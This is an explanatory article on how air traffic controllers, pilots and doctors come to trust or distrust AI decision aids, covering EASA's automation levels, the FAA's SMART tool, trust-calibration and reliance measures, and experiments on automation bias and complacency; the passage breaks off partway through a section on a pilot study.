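# Training operators to trust AI decision aids appropriately, and why aviation staff resist them

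## What AI decision-support tools do in control rooms and cockpits

An AI decision-support tool, or decision aid, warns, diagnoses or recommends while a trained person makes the decision. Air traffic controllers, pilots, doctors and people who run industrial plants use such tools. The trained person, whom researchers usually call the operator, is responsible for the outcome whether the advice was good or bad. Operators commonly follow a tool when it is wrong or ignore one that would have helped them.

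Air traffic control software may change the colour of two aircraft's labels on a radar display when it predicts that the flights will soon come too close to each other. The controller can act on the warning at once by telling one pilot to turn or to stop climbing. The controller can also check it first, by comparing the heights and headings of the aircraft with the instructions already given to them, or ignore it, perhaps because no conflict followed similar warnings that morning. Acting on a false warning causes an unnecessary turn and takes attention away from other flights, while ignoring a true one can lead to a collision. Checking takes time, which the controller may not have if the warning comes late.

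### The controller's job and the conflict alert

Controllers divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with horizontal and vertical boundaries. Rob Procter, a professor of social informatics at the University of Warwick who has observed and interviewed UK controllers, describes the system in an article that Stuff republished in 2026. One person, the tactical controller, is normally responsible for a sector at any given time, and neighbouring controllers coordinate as aircraft pass between sectors. The tactical controller directs traffic by issuing clearances, instructions to pilots about route, height, heading or speed.

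An air traffic controller's central duty is separation, which means keeping every pair of aircraft at least a minimum distance apart. For high-altitude traffic under radar, the usual minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft need to meet only one of these minimums, so flights routinely cross above and below each other.

Conflict-detection software does part of the monitoring for controllers. It uses each aircraft's position, height, speed and direction to project its path, and raises an alert if two aircraft are on course to break the horizontal and vertical separation limits at the same time. Short-term conflict alert looks roughly two minutes ahead and works as a safety net. Two minutes is a short warning because aircraft can approach each other quickly. Two airliners at the same height, flying straight at each other at 450 knots each, close the gap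 by 15 nautical miles a minute, so they are still 35 miles apart two minutes before they break the five-mile minimum. Medium-term tools also use flight plans, look up to about twenty minutes ahead, and help controllers plan.

The projection can be wrong even when it is calculated correctly. Software that assumes an aircraft will keep climbing will warn of a conflict even if the controller has told the pilot to level off, and it will miss a conflict caused by an unexpected turn. One of Procter's interviewees, a controller, recalled that colleagues were nervous when conflict alert was introduced, then gained confidence in it and learned the few situations in which it fails. The controller's figure for its accuracy, "98% of the time, or whatever they are", was a recollection, not a measurement.

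Most of this is geometry and needs no AI. Developers use machine learning for things that geometry predicts poorly, such as how fast a particular aircraft will climb. They train a model on past data instead of writing out every rule. Project Bluebird, a research collaboration between the UK air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, trains such models on tens of thousands of observations of aircraft in flight.

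### Informing, recommending and acting

A conflict alert warns the controller of a coming problem. Another tool might recommend a solution, such as turning the left-hand aircraft ten degrees. A third might send the aircraft that instruction automatically while the controller watches and can step in. Each increase in automation removes some of the work through which the operator would have noticed a mistake.

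Human-factors specialists recommended limits on automating decisions long before the current wave of AI. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a US National Research Council panel favoured heavy automation for gathering and presenting information. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, it advised that automation of decisions go no further than suggesting a preferred option. The panel also wanted controllers to carry out a suggested action themselves, by hand or by voice, because this would encourage them to review it first.

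The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since turned the same idea into a scale. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts systems by what the machine does and how much authority the person keeps, meaning the ability to decide without the machine's approval.

| EASA level | What the system does | The person's authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Prediction of climb and descent rates |
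| 1B, human assistance | Supports a choice between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts on some tasks under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
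| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while the person can override it on an alert | Limited | One operator over a fleet of drones |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | None given |

Several rules keep applicants from understating a system's level. A product with several functions takes the level of its highest-level function, that level stays the same in every mode, and an applicant in doubt must assume the higher level. The scale covers only systems that contain machine learning, so it excludes ordinary conflict alerts, which would be 1A by function, and the conventional autopilots that have landed airliners for decades under pilots' supervision. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 for tools that process information but have no direct user and no link to a decision.

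The levels describe formal authority. A tool is still Level 1B when a controller accepts every suggestion without checking it, although in practice the tool is making the decisions. EASA acknowledges this problem in the conference paper, where it warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little.

### What is in service in late 2026

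The most prominent new deployment is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, began limited use of it around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that by 12 November it covered all 22 en route centres, the facilities that handle high-altitude traffic. The expansion went ahead despite concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

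SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules and controller staffing, and recommends routes and departure times to traffic managers, who balance the flow across the whole airspace. It does not produce the warning in the case above. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the system addresses the problem that airlines and the FAA plan from different data on different timelines, so clashes may be discovered only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, stresses that controllers will continue to keep aircraft apart and that a person decides on every recommendation.

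Staff at a dedicated operations centre review each SMART recommendation around the clock, according to Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, and local facility leaders can then accept or reject it, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. By function, this puts SMART at EASA's Level 1B, although the FAA does not use the European scale. A poor suggestion would more often cause a delay or a longer route than a near miss, so people also have more time to question it than they would a conflict alert.

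Early results are limited. The FAA credits the Washington phase with rerouting about 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, according to Davis. That is about 30 hours of flying time in total. These are the agency's own figures, and they measure efficiency. They do not include how often local managers rejected a recommendation or whether they were right to, which one would need to know to judge whether staff rely on SMART sensibly.

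Airlines adopted this kind of tool earlier. Air Space Intelligence also makes Flyways AI, a similar product for dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. Alaska Airlines and other carriers use it.

Advice on separating aircraft is much further from routine use. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) stated that AI assistants had already entered operations in support of controllers, but it named no product, and its one example was better trajectory prediction, which informs controllers but does not recommend actions. Three years later, EASA's conference paper still listed assistance to controllers and aircrew among the uses the industry was exploring. Project Bluebird, a research project, is investigating software agents that would monitor a sector continuously and recommend clearances for the tactical controller to assess. These agents would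 also be Level 1B, but a wrong clearance could do far more harm than a wrong departure time. Other European groups have been investigating reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for detecting and resolving conflicts.

Cockpits are in a similar position. By 2023 some Level 1 systems for general aviation (small private aircraft) were going through certification. EASA has also worked through possible uses with manufacturers, including a visual landing guidance system with Daedalean and an auto-taxi system with Boeing. Its virtual co-pilot is a hypothetical case written to test EASA's guidance on AI. Pilots have long experience of older automation, some of it bad. The National Research Council's panel found that the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its planned route, had led to mistrust, overtrust, confusion about which mode was active and,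 in extreme cases, "some spectacular incidents and accidents".

Regulation limits how fast this can change. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would initially accept machine learning only outside the most safety-critical components, with a stricter limit for models that learn from unlabelled data. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), the first to explore Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. EASA's detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which respond to the EU's AI Act, were still a proposal in September 2026.

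Dates in older plans deserve little weight. The agency's 2020 timetable, reproduced in *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024), had single-pilot airline flights in 2030 and autonomous ones in 2035. The 2023 roadmap moved single-pilot flights to around 2035 and advanced automation to between 2035 and 2050.

### Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and acceptance

People use "trust" to mean several things, which research on these tools must keep separate. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and refers to how well it performs in the conditions in which people use it. A single accuracy figure rarely captures this. Drogoul and Palanque cite an image-recognition system for spotting debris on runways with a reported accuracy of about 94%, which they translate as one error in sixteen. The system found 1,566 real objects but missed 215, roughly one in eight, and reported 134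 that did not exist. Someone who knew only the 94% figure would expect too much of the system.

Trust is the operator's attitude that the tool will help in an uncertain situation. It is calibrated when it matches the tool's trustworthiness case by case, and researchers measure that match in several ways. Reliance is whether the operator follows the tool, checks it or sets it aside. It doesn't always reflect trust, since a controller with too many aircraft on the screen may follow a warning without trusting it much. Reliance also affects whether a tool needs formal qualification. EASA's position in the conference paper is that a tool may not need it if people fully and independently verify the output, but should have it if they use the output in safety-related work without such a check.

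Acceptance is the operator's willingness to use the tool in their own work. A controller might think a tool is accurate and still not want it, for instance because they worry about staffing or jobs.

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. They argue that these false alarms often occur because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

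When real conflicts are rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it examines 100,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are heading for a real conflict. If it catches 98 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the controller sees 98 real alerts and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than one in twenty is real. Designers can make the software less sensitive to reduce false alerts, but it will then miss more real conflicts. A controller who begins to dismiss alerts is right that most are false, but will sooner or later dismiss a real one.

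So operators who disuse a tool are not always being stubborn, and the remedy may be to change the tool rather than the operator. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for cases in which designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this will affect human performance. They note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse among operators.

The SMART rollout has already produced two competing accounts of why people are wary. Buckendorf told KUNR, "I think a lot of the skepticism comes from actually not knowing", and invited critics to come and look at the software. If he is right, information and training should reduce much of that skepticism. But in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union states that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so cannot speak to the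 system's effect on the workforce. Teaching people how the software works would not address that. What can training do about trust that is too high or too low, and why do controllers and pilots resist tools, including some that would help them? These two questions may have quite different answers.

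## What it means to trust a tool the right amount

Training can only aim at the right amount of trust if someone can say what that amount is. Much of the later research starts from Lee and See's answer in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review from the University of Iowa. They consider trust appropriate when it matches what the machine can do. They also hold that trust, in the sense used above, requires that the person has something to lose.

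People can trust a tool too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability with three properties. The basic one, calibration, is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the automation can do. They graph it with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and distrust below it.

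Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one almost equally.

Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each of a system's functions or modes according to its own record. A controller might rely on a tool's predictions for aircraft in level flight but doubt its predictions for climbing ones. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as conditions change, for instance when a storm arrives.

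According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. For example, a conflict alert may assume that a climbing aircraft will keep climbing. A controller who knows this can expect a false alert whenever they have told a climbing pilot to level off, while one who knows only the alert's track record has to see several false alerts to find the pattern.

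### An invented example with 1,000 recommendations

In an invented example, a tool gives a controller 1,000 recommendations, 800 in routine cases and 200 in bad weather. It is right 96% of the time in routine cases and 66% in bad weather, for a total of 768 + 132 = 900 correct recommendations. The controller working alone is right 85% of the time in both conditions.

| What the controller does | Correct in routine cases (of 800) | Correct in bad weather (of 200) | Correct overall |
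|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 768 | 132 | 900 |
| Never follows the tool | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Follows it only in routine cases | 768 | 170 | 938 |

Trusting the tool the right amount on average is not enough. A controller who correctly believes that the tool is right 90% of the time has reason to follow every recommendation, since the controller alone is right 85% of the time. Doing so produces 900 correct decisions, which is 50 more than the controller would make alone but 38 fewer than they would make by setting the tool aside in bad weather. In the 200 bad-weather cases, following the tool produces 68 errors, while the controller alone would make 30.

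Knowing that the weather matters may not be enough either. Suppose the controller now believes the tool is right 92% of the time in routine cases and 87% in bad weather. Both estimates have moved in the right direction, but 87% is still above 85%, so the controller still follows the tool every time and gets 900. Their trust now varies with the situation, but its resolution is too poor to change any decision.

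The controller's task in this example is easier than it could be, because the weather is visible and separates good advice from bad. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no recognisable pattern. If all of a tool's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow it if it is better than the operator on average, and never follow it if it is worse. Being selective helps only when the operator can spot an error from something in the situation, or perhaps from a confidence score on the display.

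Even when there is a pattern to learn, people seem to learn it slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, but participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task rating the AI 10 points more accurate began the next rating it 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at only about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If controllers behave the same way, those who got to know a tool on clear days will trust it too much in the first storm and lower that trust too slowly. It is far from certain that they do, since scripted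 answers about grammar and travel are very different from radar work.

Trust can also change when a tool's capability does not. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments in which people reviewed and corrected a system whose accuracy stayed the same throughout the session. Participants who reviewed its detection of objects in images thought it got worse over time, while those who reviewed its sorting of texts by topic thought it got better.

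### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance. The person answers a question, sees the tool's advice, and answers again. Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The researchers leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on themselves. Two ratios cover the rest:

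*Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person changed to the tool's right answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the tool was right*

*Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the tool was wrong*

Suppose an operator starts out wrong in 40 cases where the tool is right, and switches to the right answer in 30 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. In another 20 cases the operator starts out right while the tool is wrong, and keeps the right answer in 8. Their relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. This operator accepts correction well but resists bad advice poorly. They end up right in 38 of the 60 disagreements, compared with 40 if they had always followed the tool.

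A related approach, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses, borrows from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. For the operator above these are 0.75 and 0.60. The ability to tell good advice from bad is then

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

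where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here *d′* is about 0.42, and zero would mean accepting good and bad advice equally often. A separate number, *c*, captures the general inclination to accept or reject. This operator leans towards accepting, and can hardly tell which advice deserves it.

The distinction changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the 16 reviews so that the AI's advice was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, people whose first answer was wrong accepted right advice 30% of the time (a relative AI reliance of 0.30), and people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 72% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 0.72). The researchers took the 0.72 as a sign that people recognised wrong advice to a high degree.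 That seems too generous, because people accepted wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. They mostly stuck with their first answer, whether the advice was good or bad.

When the screen also highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 0.39, a borderline significant increase, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 0.69. People distinguished slightly better between good and bad advice, but they were still not significantly more accurate than people working alone.

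Other experiments show why researchers need to measure both whether people accept good advice and whether they reject bad advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice (higher relative AI reliance) but also more bad advice (lower relative self-reliance). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no sign that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

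Both ratios are harder to use at work than in a laboratory. Controllers usually don't write down what they would have done without an alert, so there is no first answer to compare with their final decision. Cases in which the advice is wrong and the first answer was right may also be rare. With only 20 such cases, an observed rate of 0.40 could reflect a true rate from about 0.2 to 0.6, which is too wide a range for grading a trainee.

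### What questionnaires and agreement rates leave out

Trust questionnaires are much easier to collect, but they measure an attitude, and Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the automation also affect whether operators rely on it.

How much people say they trust a tool can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI, citing its made-up facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. Questionnaires about a person's general tendency to trust automation may be even worse at predicting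 reliance. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability was constant.

Questionnaires give some useful information about trust and reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a validated three-item trust scale whose scores respond to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predict whether people intend to rely on it. But the review concludes that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment. A trust score of 6 out of 7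 may be appropriate for a reliable tool but too high for an unreliable one.

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's advice, is also flawed because it can be high even when the operator ignores the tool. In the invented example, if each decision is a yes or no and the controller's errors are unrelated to the tool's, a controller who never looks at the tool will still agree with it in 780 of the 1,000 cases, because both are usually right. A manager who saw a 78% agreement rate could easily mistake it for healthy reliance.

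Counting how often people switch to the tool's answer excludes coincidental agreement, but it doesn't show whether they were right to switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Eight also reported agreement rates and eight reported switching rates. Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was correct.

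### Two hard cases for the concept

Two controllers have each initially disagreed with a tool 100 times. The tool was right in 60 of those cases and the controller in 40. Both ended up siding with the tool 60 times, so their agreement rates on these cases are identical. But Controller A sided with it in 54 of the 60 cases where it was right and only 6 of the 40 where it was wrong, which makes 88 correct decisions. Controller B sided with it in 36 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, which makes 52 correct decisions, the number expected from siding with the tool at random 60% of the time.

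The usual definition of appropriate reliance, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state as following recommendations if and only if they are correct, does separate A from B. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that it still runs together two problems that need different remedies. Someone can follow the tool too often or too rarely overall, or can follow it at the right rate in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the tool's answer when it differs from their own, which is 0.60 for both controllers. Then they compare scores:

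- R is the best expected score for someone who uses all the available information.
- R₀ is the score from always choosing the same side, whichever is better on average.
- Rₘ is the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level.

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − actual score) ÷ (R − R₀)

If the information on the screen were enough to settle every disagreement correctly, R would be 100 and R₀ would be 60. Someone who sided with the tool 60 times could in principle pick the right 60, so Rₘ would also be 100 and neither controller would have any reliance loss. Discrimination loss would be 12/40 = 0.30 for A and 48/40 = 1.20 for B. B's value is above 1 because B made fewer correct decisions than B would have by following the tool every time. Persuading B to do that would gain eight correct decisions, while teaching B to tell good advice from bad could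 gain up to 48.

Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in data from an earlier experiment, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led participants to rely on the AI too much. Participants did over-rely on it, but correcting how often they relied on it would have recovered very little of the lost performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The main estimate of R was an upper bound and probably overstates what anyone could have achieved, but the team reports that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions. If this holds for operators too, a course that only tells them to trust a tool more, or to trust it less, would help them little.

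The other hard case is an operator who checks every output of a tool that never errs. On Lee and See's graph this looks like distrust, since the operator's trust falls short of the tool's capability. Only one of Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios can be calculated, because the other, relative self-reliance, requires some wrong advice. They also propose to call reliance appropriate only when the person and the tool together outperform each of them alone. Nobody can outperform a perfect tool, so that test wrongly implies that nobody could rely on one appropriately.

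An operator can know that a tool hasn't erred yet, but not that it never will. After 300 correct outputs in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%, provided that conditions stay the same. Whether to keep checking depends on how long a check takes, what else needs attention and how bad a missed error would be. It is sensible for a pilot to spend two seconds confirming a radio frequency, but a controller with the same trust in the tool may be wrong to work through the geometry of every alert while other aircraft wait for instructions. It seems fairer to judge an operator's trust against the evidence they have had than against a true error rate that nobody can observe.

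Measures that use only final answers also can't show whether operators check the tool's output. An operator who checks everything and one who checks nothing get the same score until the tool fails.

### Criticisms of calibration in 2026, and replies

Some recent criticism concerns measurement. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that estimates a user's trust and a system's trustworthiness during a conversation and acts on the difference between them. The testbed reported "under-trust" at the start of every session, before the user and the system had exchanged any messages, because the two estimates drew on different kinds of information. The paper recommends comparing the underlying evidence instead of two summary numbers. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios avoid this problem because they never subtract a trust score from a performance score. However, they don't measure trust, which is what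 an operator relies on in conditions that the test didn't include.

Raees and Papangelis add that researchers don't agree on what counts as appropriate reliance. If a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, that is over-reliance under the traditional definition. Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out, and a third school calls it "detrimental reliance". Researchers could avoid much of this problem by publishing the counts for all eight combinations of right or wrong initial answer, advice and final answer, so that anyone could calculate the measure they prefer. A harder problem is that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so there is little evidence on how professionals score on any of these measures.

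Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibrated trust as a goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path and the hiker takes it, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy perfectly, but we learn almost nothing from this about whether the decision was good. Waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might have been better than taking either path.

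Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust requires someone who can say whether the tool's output was correct, a fixed standard, and a settled list of options and goals. Those conditions hold in what decision theorists call small-world problems. In large-world problems, people are still working out what they want and what could happen, and the tool may change their minds about both. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as useful for well-defined problems, but they think researchers have applied it to medicine, policing and finance without checking whether it fits.

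Benk and Sokol argue, rightly it seems, that mathematics of the kind Guo and colleagues supply can improve calibration only once someone has settled the decision problem. Guo and colleagues' framework does avoid the problem Benk and Sokol see in judging people by outcomes. It scores a decision by what a well-informed person could have expected at the time, so a controller who follows good advice does not score lower because of bad luck.

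Keeping aircraft apart is close to a small-world problem, because the limits are fixed in miles and feet and two aircraft either break them or don't. But a controller who turns an aircraft after an alert never finds out whether the conflict would have happened, so trainers may need a simulator to replay the traffic without the turn. Managing traffic flow is less like a small-world problem. When a manager weighs a delay for one flight against a longer route for another, there may be no correct answer to compare with a recommendation from SMART. A manager who rejects the recommendation may accept all of its predictions but disagree about which flight should wait.

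## Why people follow wrong advice and miss what a tool misses

Operators sometimes follow a tool's wrong advice even though they know it makes mistakes and have better information on the same screen. Researchers call this automation bias. It means letting a tool's output replace one's own search for information and judgment of it, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as turning an aircraft to avoid a conflict that does not exist. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when two aircraft converge and no alert appears.

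The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying airline cockpits. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly. Some medical researchers use the term more loosely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues define it as the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. A doctor who sensibly favours the suggestions of a more accurate tool would be biased under that definition, but not under Mosier's.

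Complacency, or checking a tool less than the situation requires, is closely related to automation bias. Automation bias shows up in decisions, while complacency describes how someone monitors, so a controller can be complacent for years without making an error if the tool happens to work. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to advice the tool fails to give. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a controller who has stopped looking at the traffic can both follow wrong advice and miss what the tool misses.

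### Students with a fallible aid and perfect gauges

People also miss things when they have no tool, so an experiment on automation bias needs a group without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included such a group. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events.

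Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The averages below come from Skitka's account to NASA in *Automation*.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
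|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed (65%) | Not applicable |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. The events that the aid failed to announce were not especially hard to notice, since students without it missed almost none of them, but the aid made people stop looking for them.

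According to the abstract of the journal article, the unaided group outperformed the aided one, but by the totals in Skitka's report it did so only on the twelve events where the aid failed. The aided students gave about 6 fewer correct responses on those events and about 11 more on the 88 ordinary ones, for a net gain of 5. Such an aid would do more harm than good if a mistake on one of the twelve events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the others.

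Overestimating the aid does not explain why the students followed it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. They relied on it too much even though their stated trust was too low. Commission errors were more closely tied to how far students felt the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map (a correlation of 0.66). The students answered those questions afterwards, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

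The participants were undergraduates doing a button-pressing task for course credit, and no lives were at stake. But the design makes their error unusually clear, because they could have found the right answer each time by glancing at a gauge they knew to be infallible. Real operators rarely have a source like that.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A doctor who follows a tool that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, but that doesn't necessarily mean she is biased. Suppose she judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases and would be right 85% of the time on her own. If she always follows the tool, she makes 50 errors instead of 150.

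She could do better still by reading each scan herself and overruling the tool when she disagrees, but only if she corrects more of its 50 errors than she wrongly overrules of its 950 right answers. If she catches 30 of the 50, she can wrongly overrule at most 30 of the 950, or about 3%. Beyond that, she would make fewer errors by always following the tool. In general, the share of wrong advice she catches has to be more than 19 times the share of right advice she rejects. But if missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, it can be worth overruling the tool whenever it clears a suspicious scan, even if she makes more errors in total.

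The doctor has made a commission error, but whether she was biased depends on how she used the evidence. If she studied the scan, found it ambiguous and let the tool's advice decide, she deferred reasonably to a better source and was unlucky. If she glanced at the scan only to confirm the tool's answer, and missed a clear sign that she would have spotted without the tool, she was biased. She would have been just as biased if she had done this when the tool was right, but nobody would have noticed.

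Treating all deference as bias would also hide cases where doctors defer too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, an insignificant difference. The model alone scored 92%. Deference may also partly explain why AI helps in routine screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 with standard reading.

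### How checking declines

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman, who had helped define misuse and disuse, and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments to explain why checking declines. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a controller with a new conflict tool might at first check every alert against the display. The alerts prove correct, and each check takes a few seconds and almost never changes the decision. Meanwhile, other pilots are calling and other aircraft need instructions, so the controller starts to check less often or less thoroughly. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention in this way.

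When a controller skips a check, nothing bad happens most of the time, because the tool is usually right. The controller comes to believe that skipping checks is safe and skips more of them. If one alert in 1,000 is wrong and the controller handles ten per shift, wrong alerts will be 100 shifts apart on average, which is long enough for a habit to form. Noticing a failure can send the controller back to checking, but a controller who checks little is less likely to notice one. The strength of this cycle depends on factors such as the controller's attitudes, the workload and how consistently the tool performs.

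When the tool fails, the controller may not look for evidence that contradicts it, may look at that evidence without taking it in, or may take it in but give it too little weight. A reminder to look would help only in the first case.

Skitka's scenario experiments suggest that the main problem is people failing to check other information. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with two engines. A computer reported that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told the students how reliable each source was, varying the figures over 18 questions, and asked which engine they would shut down. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), the average was 0.01. People mostly chose the more reliable source, whichever it was. A version about a car's warning system, with 69 other students, gave an average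 of −0.01.

When the students could see both sources, they showed no preference for the computer on average, though some leaned towards it and others towards the gauges. They were also told how reliable each source was, which made the problem easier than it is at work, where operators have to estimate reliability while doing something else.

### Airline pilots and the false fire warning

Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights. In one event, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the display that reports engine problems showed a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs of one, it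 would be safer to leave the engine running.

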